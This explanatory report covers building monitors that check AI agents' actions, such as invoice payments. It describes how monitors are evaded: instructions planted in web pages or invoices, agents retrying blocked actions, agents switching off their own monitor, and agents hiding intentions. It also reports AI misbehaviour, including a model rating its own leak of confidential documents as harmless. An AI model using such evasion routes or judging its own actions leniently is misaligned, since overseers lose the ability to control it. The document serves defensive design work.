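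A tool call is more revealing because it is short, concrete and the part that takes effect. Anthropic tested its monitor with different inputs. The version that read only tool calls missed the fewest bad actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it couldn't see their requests. Adding the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls made the monitor worse at catching overreach. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. Anthropic chose to show the monitor the user's messages and the tool calls.

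The drawback is that the monitor can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

Anthropic has since given the monitor more facts, but from sources other than the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and tells the monitor. It also looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks before and after a round of changes that mainly added such context, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A supplier register could help an accounts monitor in the same way, provided that ordinary software fetches the entry, because if the working agent supplies it, the monitor has to trust the agent again.

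Google lets its monitor read even less. The Chrome browser has an agent that can shop or fill in forms for the user, and any web page it visits may contain planted instructions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The critic reads only metadata about the action and never the unfiltered web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Parker accepts that the critic has less context than the agent, but argues that its job of approving or rejecting actions is also simpler. When the critic rejects an action, it gives the agent feedback and the agent plans again. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user. Google still used this design in August 2026, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026).

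Parker reports no error rates for the critic, but restricting what the critic can read means it can miss a payment to the wrong account. If the goal is to pay this month's invoices, "Pay $8,400 to account 5521" fits that goal no matter who owns the account, and a critic that can't read the invoice or the register has no basis for rejecting it. The restriction also doesn't fully protect the critic from manipulation. The agent that wrote the proposal has read the page, so an attacker can still try to influence the critic through the agent.

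Chrome uses fixed checks as well as the critic. These checks limit model-generated web addresses to known public ones and make the agent ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* reports that the reviewing agent reads the user's messages, the working agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find out where "job abc123" came from. But it also reads more text that an attacker or the working agent could have written, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. Anthropic's comparison favours the narrower record, but it included few real cases of overreach, and a monitor that has to verify facts may need more information.

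When several agents work together, the monitor also needs to see the messages between them. Suppose staff ask an orchestrator to prepare the month's payments for approval, and it tells a subagent to pay all open invoices. A monitor that read only the subagent's record would see payments that matched the instructions. Anthropic noticed this problem in Claude Code, where the subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message. Its monitor therefore checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still recognisable as an agent's decision rather than a user's request. The monitor then checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews the whole record at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

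Reading every message adds to the monitor's work, and free text can carry instructions that nobody intended to pass on. IMDA suggests that agents communicate through fixed fields instead. A rule engine can then check a message such as "Prepare payment, invoice 5531, do not send."

The last possible input is the agent's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning may be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent might write that a new account number doesn't match the register, but that it will use the number anyway because the email sounds convincing. The payment command wouldn't show this reasoning.

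Anthropic found that its monitor does better without the agent's prose, but that monitor has a different job. It decides whether the user agreed to an action, and a good excuse can mislead it, whereas the other monitor searches the reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic considers the methods complementary, because a model's actions may reveal intentions it hides, and its reasoning may be revealing even when an action looks harmless. A company that wants both could let a separate monitor read the reasoning and stop actions but never clear them, so that a persuasive justification would gain the agent nothing. But reasoning is long, so it takes a lot of compute to check, and it isn't always available. The Codex reviewer, for example, does not receive the working agent's hidden reasoning.

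### Before the action or after it

A check before the action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. In Claude Code, each check requires another exchange with a model, which mainly slows down shell commands and network operations. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can do little damage, and the reviewer checks only the actions the agent asks to take outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 within the sandbox, without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

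So only about 7% of actions had to wait for review. The reviewer doesn't see the other 93% unless they appear in a later request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could misbehave inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless, and they don't claim the reviewer protects against this.

Another way to save time is to check quickly first and reason only when necessary. Anthropic's monitor begins with a one-word answer, block or allow, and leans towards blocking. The model reasons through the case and decides again only if the first answer is "block". The quick check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look makes the monitor tolerable to use by cutting this to 0.4%, but it also clears some actions that the quick check had rightly blocked. This raises the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%, so most of the misses in Anthropic's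 test came from the second look.

Chrome uses a third method for part of its checking. A model looks for planted instructions while the agent plans its next step, so the agent loses little time waiting.

Checking actions after they happen doesn't delay the agent, and the monitor can read the whole record, including the outcome. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. OpenAI hopes that a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen.

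Checking an action after the agent has taken it is good enough if the company can undo the action. Khurana's Monitor examines each step after the agent has run it, which works because the system keeps the earlier data and can restore it. But a company that discovers a fraudulent transfer the next morning may never recover the money.

### How much power to give it

A monitor's powers can range from logging and raising flags to pausing the agent, blocking an action or shutting the agent down. IMDA mentions reviewing minor alerts at a scheduled time, halting the agent after a serious alert, and terminating the agent and switching to a fallback after a catastrophic malfunction.

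The more a monitor is allowed to do, the more harm its mistakes can cause. Suppose a company pays 400 invoices a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of the good ones, the same error rate that Anthropic's monitor has on harmless commands. That makes one or two false alarms a day. If the monitor can only alert a clerk, the clerk loses a few minutes. If it can block payments, one or two suppliers wait for their money. If every alarm shuts the agent down, and the errors fall at random, the whole payment run stops on about four days out of five. An outsider could then also stop the company's payments by sending one sufficiently suspicious invoice.

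Letting a monitor correct actions, as Gartner's "protectors" can, is even riskier. A monitor that replaces an account number it has flagged as wrong can itself send money to the wrong place, and nothing checks the monitor. A monitor that can only refuse actions might delay a payment but can't misdirect it. OpenAI similarly limits its reviewer, which can approve a single request but can't expand the agent's standing permissions.

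When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else. This is often what the company wants. In OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals. But every new attempt is another chance for the monitor to make a mistake. If it missed 17% of bad actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that kept trying would get a bad action past it within three attempts 43% of the time, and within twenty attempts 98% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but some limit on attempts is clearly necessary. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. After each refusal, it also tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround.

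### When no verdict arrives

When a monitor crashes, times out or returns an answer the software can't read, the gateway has to either let the action through ("fail open") or refuse it ("fail closed").

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents, can send an agent's plan to an outside monitor, together with the chat history and the inputs for each tool. The monitor has one second to reply. In Microsoft's account of the feature, the agent assumed approval if no reply came in time. But CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for one such monitor, describes a setting that lets a company choose whether to allow or block the plan when no reply comes.

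One second is a short time for a language model to reason about a payment. If payments go through when the monitor doesn't answer in time, they will go unchecked whenever it is overloaded, which may well be when the agents are busiest or something has gone wrong. An attacker could also try to cause a timeout, perhaps with a very long document.

Anthropic's Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it refuses an action if no verdict arrives. It can also end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals, with a note to the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. This distinction is useful because an agent that mistook a timeout for a refusal might abandon a legitimate payment and look for a workaround.

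A monitor can also fail because the agent has changed it. An agent might do this without malice, for example by switching off the component that produces an error message it is trying to clear. Anthropic's software therefore requires review of changes to Claude Code's settings, even if a user's rule allows them. By default, the monitor also blocks attempts to alter the record of a session. These measures help, but they rely on a fallible model to protect its own settings and logs.

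It is safer to put them where the agent has no access. Terminal 3's payroll agent works with reference codes for employees and never receives salaries or bank details, which stay inside secure hardware. The hardware records every step, including blocked ones, in a log that nobody can alter.

### Separating the judge from the enforcer

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) combines many of these choices in one design. The working agent, called the "proposer", suggests an action or a plan. The monitor, called the "safety oracle", scores it. An enforcement layer, which does the gateway's job, applies the company's policy to the score. A group of governance agents looks for the oracle's mistakes and corrects them.

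The oracle does not decide what happens. It returns a safety score, *s*, and a measure of how unsure it is about that score, *u*. The governance side adds a third number, *u*ₐ, which measures how little anyone has checked the oracle on cases of this kind. The enforcement layer then follows a short rule:

- if *u* or *u*ₐ reaches its threshold, hold the action and send the case for checking
- otherwise, if *s* is unsafe, block the action
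- otherwise, allow it, perhaps with a check later

The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. A blurred scan might lower the oracle's confidence in its reading of an invoice, which raises *u*. The oracle might read the company's first invoice in Japanese yen with full confidence, but nobody has tested it on yen invoices, so *u*ₐ is high and the payment is held. A monitor that reported only its own confidence would let that payment through.

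The enforcement layer can also return a proposal to the agent for revision. If the oracle takes too long to respond, the system blocks high-risk actions but may allow lower-risk ones, as long as it logs them and sends them for review. After repeated failures, a circuit breaker switches the whole system to a reduced mode.

The governance agents have five roles, any of which a person could fill instead. A red team searches for unsafe actions that the oracle would pass, a blue team watches the live system, and a verification team compares suspicious cases with the company's written rules. A triage team decides what to deal with first, and a refinement team prepares the corrections. They communicate only through a shared record that they can add to but not delete from. Among the cases the red team finds, the triage team prioritizes those that the oracle confidently rated safe. This makes sense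 because the enforcement layer already catches cases the oracle is unsure about but lets its confident mistakes through.

Separating the roles also makes repairs easier. If the oracle has accepted a price quote as proof of an order, the company can correct that judgement without changing the agent that pays invoices. The correction carries a signature and a version number, and the team tests it against old cases before release. If it causes new problems, the company can restore the previous version.

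Malomgré and Simoens tried the design in two demonstrations. In the first, the oracle was a learned scoring function over a grid of 8,000 points in space. It should have given high scores only near an expert's path, but it also gave them to 4,927 other points. Twelve rounds of corrections removed all these errors and left the 783 points near the path intact. The second demonstration used a simulated assistant that drafts replies to patients. At first the system allowed six of fifteen replies and held nine for review. Two updates later it allowed nine, blocked six and held none, although the assistant had not changed.

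Each run used the same fifteen cases, so the second result shows that the repair process works on known cases but gives little evidence about new ones. Malomgré and Simoens say they tested whether the design runs, not whether it is safe in a clinic, and that the cost of human review and the delay need further study. Five governance teams would be too many for most companies. The three-line rule and the version numbers are easy to copy, although somebody has to keep track of what the monitor has been tested on.

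### A monitor for the invoice agent

Suppose the company with 400 invoices a day wants to build its monitor. That is too many for one clerk to check with care.

The gateway applies the rules first. The working agent proposes a supplier's reference number, an invoice number and an amount, but no bank account. The gateway looks up the account in the supplier register, much as Terminal 3 keeps bank details away from its payroll agent, so altering the account number on an invoice has no effect. To redirect the money, a fraudster would have to get the register changed, which requires an employee to phone the supplier on the number already on file. The gateway also rejects duplicates and sends every payment over $10,000 to a person.

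That leaves the model to decide whether someone at the company ordered this work at this price. The gateway gives the monitor the proposed payment, the staff's instructions, the order, and the description on the invoice, but not the agent's explanation. The monitor can't be as isolated as Chrome's critic, because it has to read the supplier's description, "additional deep clean, as discussed", to judge it. The gateway marks the description as the supplier's text, which makes the monitor less likely to follow instructions planted there but doesn't remove the risk. If no order or message mentions a deep clean, the monitor refers the invoice to a clerk.

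The monitor checks every payment before the money moves. Suppliers are used to waiting days, so it can spend half a minute reasoning about each invoice and doesn't need a quick first stage. Once a week, a rule engine checks the completed payments for patterns that no single invoice would show, such as a supplier splitting a $15,000 bill in two to stay under the limit.

The monitor may allow a payment, block it or refer it to a person. It cannot edit a payment or shut the agent down. The gateway pauses the agent after three blocks in a row, and a person decides whether to restart it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, so the cause is probably a batch of bad invoices or a fault in the monitor.

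If no verdict arrives within two minutes, the gateway resends the request once and then holds the payment. It holds small payments too, because a late payment does little harm and a fraudster could easily send many small invoices. During a long outage, a clerk checks the urgent invoices by hand.

The monitor runs under its own account, with read-only access to the register and the orders. Only the gateway has the bank login. The gateway writes the log to a server where neither the agent nor the monitor can change anything, and each entry includes the version of the monitor's model and instructions. When staff discover a bad payment, they can find every other payment that the same version approved.

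## Choosing a monitor that does not share the agent's errors

The company with 400 invoices a day still has to choose a model for its monitor. The easiest choice is the model that already runs the working agent. Choosing one from another developer, as many people would, only partly avoids repeating the agent's mistakes, because models from different developers share many of their errors. A more accurate monitor often helps as much as a less similar one. The best-supported finding is that a model should not judge an action in the same conversation in which it proposed it. This problem is easier to fix than errors shared between models.

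### Why two models make the same mistake

Suppose a supplier emails a pro forma invoice, which is a quotation laid out like a bill. Nobody owes anything on it yet. The working agent mistakes it for an ordinary invoice and proposes paying it, and the monitor makes the same mistake and allows the payment. In the log, this looks the same as two models correctly approving a genuine bill.

Models from different developers can make the same errors for several reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a confusion that is common on the web can end up in all of them. They also use similar training methods. Some models share ancestry because one company has adapted another's model or trained its own on the other's answers. And some cases, such as a badly smudged scan, are hard for any reader.

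A buyer who wants a monitor that is independent of the agent can't always tell which models are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two Llama models from Meta, one based on the other, the figure was 97%. For Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, it was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

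### What agreement is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out how often two models make the same mistake. Two models each judge a set of false claims. The share of those claims that both accept is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the false claims that the first and second models accept. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as the two models err on the same claims more often. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is what the correlation adds.

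Suppose the working agent accepts 10% of bad invoices and the monitor would accept 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured, both accept about 2.5%. The most it can be is 5%, since the monitor accepts no more than that. (The correlation is then about 0.69. It can't reach 1 when the two error rates differ.)

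These percentages are shares of all bad invoices, but the monitor sees only the ones the agent proposes to pay. Out of 1,000 bad invoices, the agent would propose paying 100. Of those 100, the monitor would let through 5 if the errors are independent, about 25 at a correlation of 0.3, and 50 in the worst case. So the same monitor that misses 5% of bad invoices when tested alone could miss about 25% of the bad invoices it sees at work.

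The formula also helps to compare candidate monitors, as in the table below. The table keeps the agent's error rate at 10% and uses two correlations from Gorbett and colleagues, 0.36 for models of the same family (such as the Llama series) and 0.26 for models of different families. The monitors' error rates are invented.

| Monitor | Its own error rate | Correlation with the agent | Bad invoices paid, per 1,000 |
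|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 29 |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 22 |
| Different family, weaker | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| Same family, stronger | 3% | 0.36 | 21 |

Changing the model family saves about as many invoices as keeping the same family and cutting the error rate from 5% to 3%. But if the new model is much weaker, the company ends up worse off.

### How alike the models are

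Kim and colleagues found the 60% agreement on wrong answers, mentioned earlier, among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33% agreement. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated across models.

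The researchers then looked at what predicts a high rate of agreement. The rate was higher for models from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company.

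The 60% can't be used as the correlation in the formula. A monitor that decides only whether to allow a payment can be wrong about a bad invoice only by allowing it, so it always agrees with the agent when both are wrong. The figure does suggest that errors have common causes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent models. It tested 15 models on legal questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

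Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a complication in such comparisons, which is that two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent: both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues therefore count only the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

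similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also handles questions with several options and accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, then used this measure to compare each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity was higher in the more accurate bands, and harder questions explained little of the increase. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if this trend has continued since early 2025, a monitor and an agent built on them are more likely to share the mistakes that remain.

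### Does a different family help?

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues reported the most direct test of the usual advice. They used 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Every model judged the same claims, taken from five collections that include number comparisons, film reviews and popular misconceptions. The researchers then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families.

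Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models belong to different families is little help in predicting how many errors they share.

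Both methods used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. A company that rents its models usually can't use probes because it has no access to that activity. Gorbett and colleagues also tested the models' yes-or-no answers. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the first kind of probe. Almost all of the difference came from the probes' higher accuracy, and the probes' errors were no less correlated than the errors in the answers.

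The monitor's model family can still matter. The probes in this comparison were wrong about a fifth of the time, and at that rate, chance alone accounts for about half of the shared error. When both models are more accurate, chance overlap shrinks quickly and correlation accounts for most of the remaining shared error. For example, with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the shared error is about 2.5 percentage points, of which correlation contributes about 2. Choosing a monitor from a different family could therefore help a company more if it uses today's best models, provided that errors really are less correlated across families.

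The larger limitation is that both models judged fixed claims. In monitoring, one model judges an action that the other produced, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more in that case. They also switched off reasoning in the six models where it was optional, so the results may not apply to a monitor that reasons before answering.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

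To measure shared error, a company normally needs cases where it already knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without such cases. They pair claims so that exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so the company can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false.

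In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both models accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the true rate of shared error is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The method can detect these contradictions, which give a "consistency floor" of 6%, the minimum rate of shared error. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the method can't distinguish them from correct ones.

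The floor captured between 30% and 78% of the shared error in the models' yes-or-no answers, adjusted as before, depending on the collection of claims. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a company would most want to use, so a low floor is not evidence that two models err independently.

The accounts department could try this by asking both models, in separate sessions, whether "somebody ordered the work on this invoice" and whether "nobody ordered the work on this invoice". Exactly one of the two statements must be true. "We have paid this invoice in full" and "we have paid nothing on this invoice" would not work, because both are false after a part payment. The method identifies payments to stop only where the contradiction appears, but a company can use it to detect that two models fail together before anybody has labelled any invoices.

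### Models that judge their own work

A monitor built on the agent's own model also tends to rate its own output, and output like it, too highly. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

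Part of a judge's tendency to score similar models higher comes from shared errors rather than favouritism. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will mark it correct whenever another model gives it, and similar models give it more often.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a monitor's situation in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, because their models checked answers that a model had actually produced. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, and compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. For each arrangement they calculated the "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time, and 85% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

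Gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different family and smallest when it checked its own. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. These results support choosing a monitor from a different family more strongly than the small effect in Gorbett and colleagues' study does, though the largest model had 72 billion parameters and the tasks were exam questions and puzzles.

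Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from checking themselves because they have already checked their work while writing the solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% or 2% of those by two older families.

The type of task also matters. Sudoku and mathematics were easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact took much the same knowledge as supplying it. Most invoices require both kinds of checking. Any competent model can check whether the lines add up to the total, but a model that doesn't know what "pro forma" means will lack that knowledge as a monitor too.

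### The same model in a new session

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same agent actions, including code changes and email use, in different contexts. In one version, the action appeared in a new conversation as material to review. In another, it appeared in the conversation as something the model itself had just done, followed by a request to rate it.

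The second arrangement made the models more lenient. In a new conversation, a model rated a working code change above a faulty one in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 89% when the model rated its own change in the same response where it wrote the change. In another test, models became up to five times as likely to approve a code change that carried out a planted malicious instruction. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself.

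More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. Stating who had written the code also made little difference. In a new conversation, a model told "you wrote this" judged about as strictly as one told that another model had written it. The leniency came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, so a company can easily avoid it by pasting the action into a new session for the monitor, even if it uses the same model. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers can overlook the problem if they test a monitor only on actions that another model produced, since the bias is often weak or absent in those tests.

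A model that reviews its own work in a new session has no new knowledge to draw on. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and compared 900 reviews of the samples. Reviews by the same model in a new session scored only slightly higher than reviews in the original conversation, and the difference could be due to chance. The errors found by two reviews also overlapped more when the same model did both. Of the errors that at least one review found, both found 52% to 62% when the reviews came from the same model, and 37% to 46% when they came from different models.

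### Stronger and weaker monitors

Different models find different errors, but how many they find depends heavily on how good they are. Given only the text to review, GPT-5.4 found 40% of the errors in Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 29%, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the text, found 27%, and the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash found 24%. Flash therefore did no better than Claude, even though it comes from another developer. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude is no longer statistically significant once false reports are also counted. Claude was also at a disadvantage because many of its reviews were in English and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. Song concludes that the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one.

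In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents reviewed each other's programs, and the direction made all the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 91.4% of 116 programming problems and GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6%. The reviewer read each program, without running it, and submitted a final version:

| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
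|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13, whereas Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs helped. Both pairings used models from different developers, so diversity can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs considerably, which is some evidence for same-model review when the first attempt is weak. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs still produced slightly fewer correct programs than Claude wrote alone. A company with a much stronger model available for monitoring should consider whether that model should do the task instead.

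These reviewers could rewrite the program. A monitor that can only block payments would not have broken anything, but its mistakes would have been false alarms. Kim and colleagues explain that a weak judge raises false alarms because it can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. If the working agent correctly recognises an unusual but valid tax rate that the monitor doesn't know, the monitor blocks the payment and the supplier has to wait for the money.

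Monitors also raise false alarms when they are unfamiliar with another developer's products. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false reports from other developers' models in Song's experiment reflected gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these said that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist.

A small model isn't always a bad choice, however. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave 90 code changes written by agents to three Claude models of different sizes. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before it answers. The share of wrong changes that each one accepted was:

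| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (largest) | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (smallest) | 78% | 51% |

At high effort, the smallest model scored within six points of the largest, and raising either model's effort helped more than switching to a larger model. A Haiku review at high effort cost about 8% as much as an Opus review at medium effort, but Shen and colleagues could not establish which was more accurate.

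Even the best setting let 45% of the wrong changes through, so none of them made a good gate. The rate is high partly because the researchers chose wrong changes that had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, it is also debatable whether the original request required what the stricter test checked. Still, these are recent models, and a monitor's hardest cases will also be actions that look right and have passed simpler checks.

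A monitor's strictness also varies with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares models that checked agents' work against a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 became more permissive and Claude was the strict one. This is some evidence against the idea that all models fail in the same way. It also means that a model's good record in checking code is a poor guide to how it will check invoices.

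### Different evidence and a clear job

A monitor can differ from the agent in what it reads and what task it has, as well as in the model it runs on. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the crucial error before the failure happened. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues argue that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. They did not run such a judge, and the crucial evidence is easier to recognise once the run is known to have failed. But the result suggests that many errors come from not examining the available evidence, which even a monitor with the same training as the agent can do.

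In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that then ran unattended, along with checks meant to detect failures. They then changed the programs' environment so that the programs failed. In four of five settings, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures. Yet once someone called it back, Codex could repair most of the failures its checks had missed.

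Codex largely lacked a clear idea of what the checks were for. When the instructions explained that a failed check was the only thing that would call the agent back, the same model's misses fell from 69% to 6% in an arcade game and from 95% to 0% in a report-writing task. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% or more, so clear instructions seem to help only a model that is capable enough to use them. In four of the settings, a program could observe its own success, so a one-line rule could raise an alarm when successes fell by half. This rule missed only 7% to 9% of the failures in three of those settings and 25% in the fourth.

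A monitor that checks invoices should have evidence that the agent's mistake can't affect. Two models may both mistake a pro forma invoice for a bill, but a delivery record showing that the goods never arrived doesn't depend on either model's training. A rule engine can require a record of delivery before any payment for goods. The monitor's instructions should also state that its job is to find reasons why the company might not owe the money, and that no one will check after it.

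### Picking a model for the invoice monitor

Suppose the working agent runs on a mid-priced model. The company might consider four monitors: the same model in a new session, the same developer's strongest model, and a strong and a cheap model from another developer. The same developer's strongest model is the hardest to judge from the research. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make somewhat more similar errors, and Lu and colleagues found that checking within a model family helps less than checking across families. However, the table of invented monitors shows that higher accuracy can make up for this.

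Price need not decide which model to use as the monitor. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a review cost about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku, averaged over the three effort levels. At those prices, 400 reviews a day would cost about $35 with Opus and $2 with Haiku. Checking an invoice is probably less work than checking code, so the actual cost may be lower. A single $8,400 payment to the wrong party would cost as much as eight months of Opus reviews.

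The company can then test all four candidates on its own invoices. It should collect bad invoices that the working agent has proposed paying, because testing a monitor on other bad invoices shows little about the errors it shares with the agent. It also needs several hundred good invoices to count false alarms. Every candidate should get the same records and instructions, in a new session and at high effort.

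With 100 bad invoices, such a trial will show that a monitor that misses 50 is worse than one that misses 22. It can't reliably distinguish one that misses 29 from one that misses 22, which is the difference between a monitor from the same family and one from another family in the invented example. If two candidates' results are that close, the model from the other developer is the better choice, unless the company has good reason not to send its suppliers' details to a second AI firm. The company should repeat the trial when either model changes, because a new version of the working agent may make fewer mistakes overall but more of the ones that the monitor misses.

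## Combining several monitors

Even the best monitor in the company's trial will let some bad invoices through. Adding a second or third monitor usually helps less than you might expect, because monitors tend to miss the same invoices. Extra monitors help most when each one checks the payment against a different record. The company also needs a rule for what the gateway does when monitors disagree. A rule that stops more fraud usually delays more good payments.

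### Unanimity, majority and averages

Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of bad invoices and blocks 2% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The result depends on how many approvals the gateway requires:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| One approval is enough | 27% | under 0.001% |

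Out of 400 good invoices a day, one monitor would hold up 8. Three monitors that must all approve would hold up about 24, while a majority vote among the three would hold up only one every other day. The six cyber security agencies recommend consensus for high-stakes actions. Consensus is a form of unanimity, so it reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

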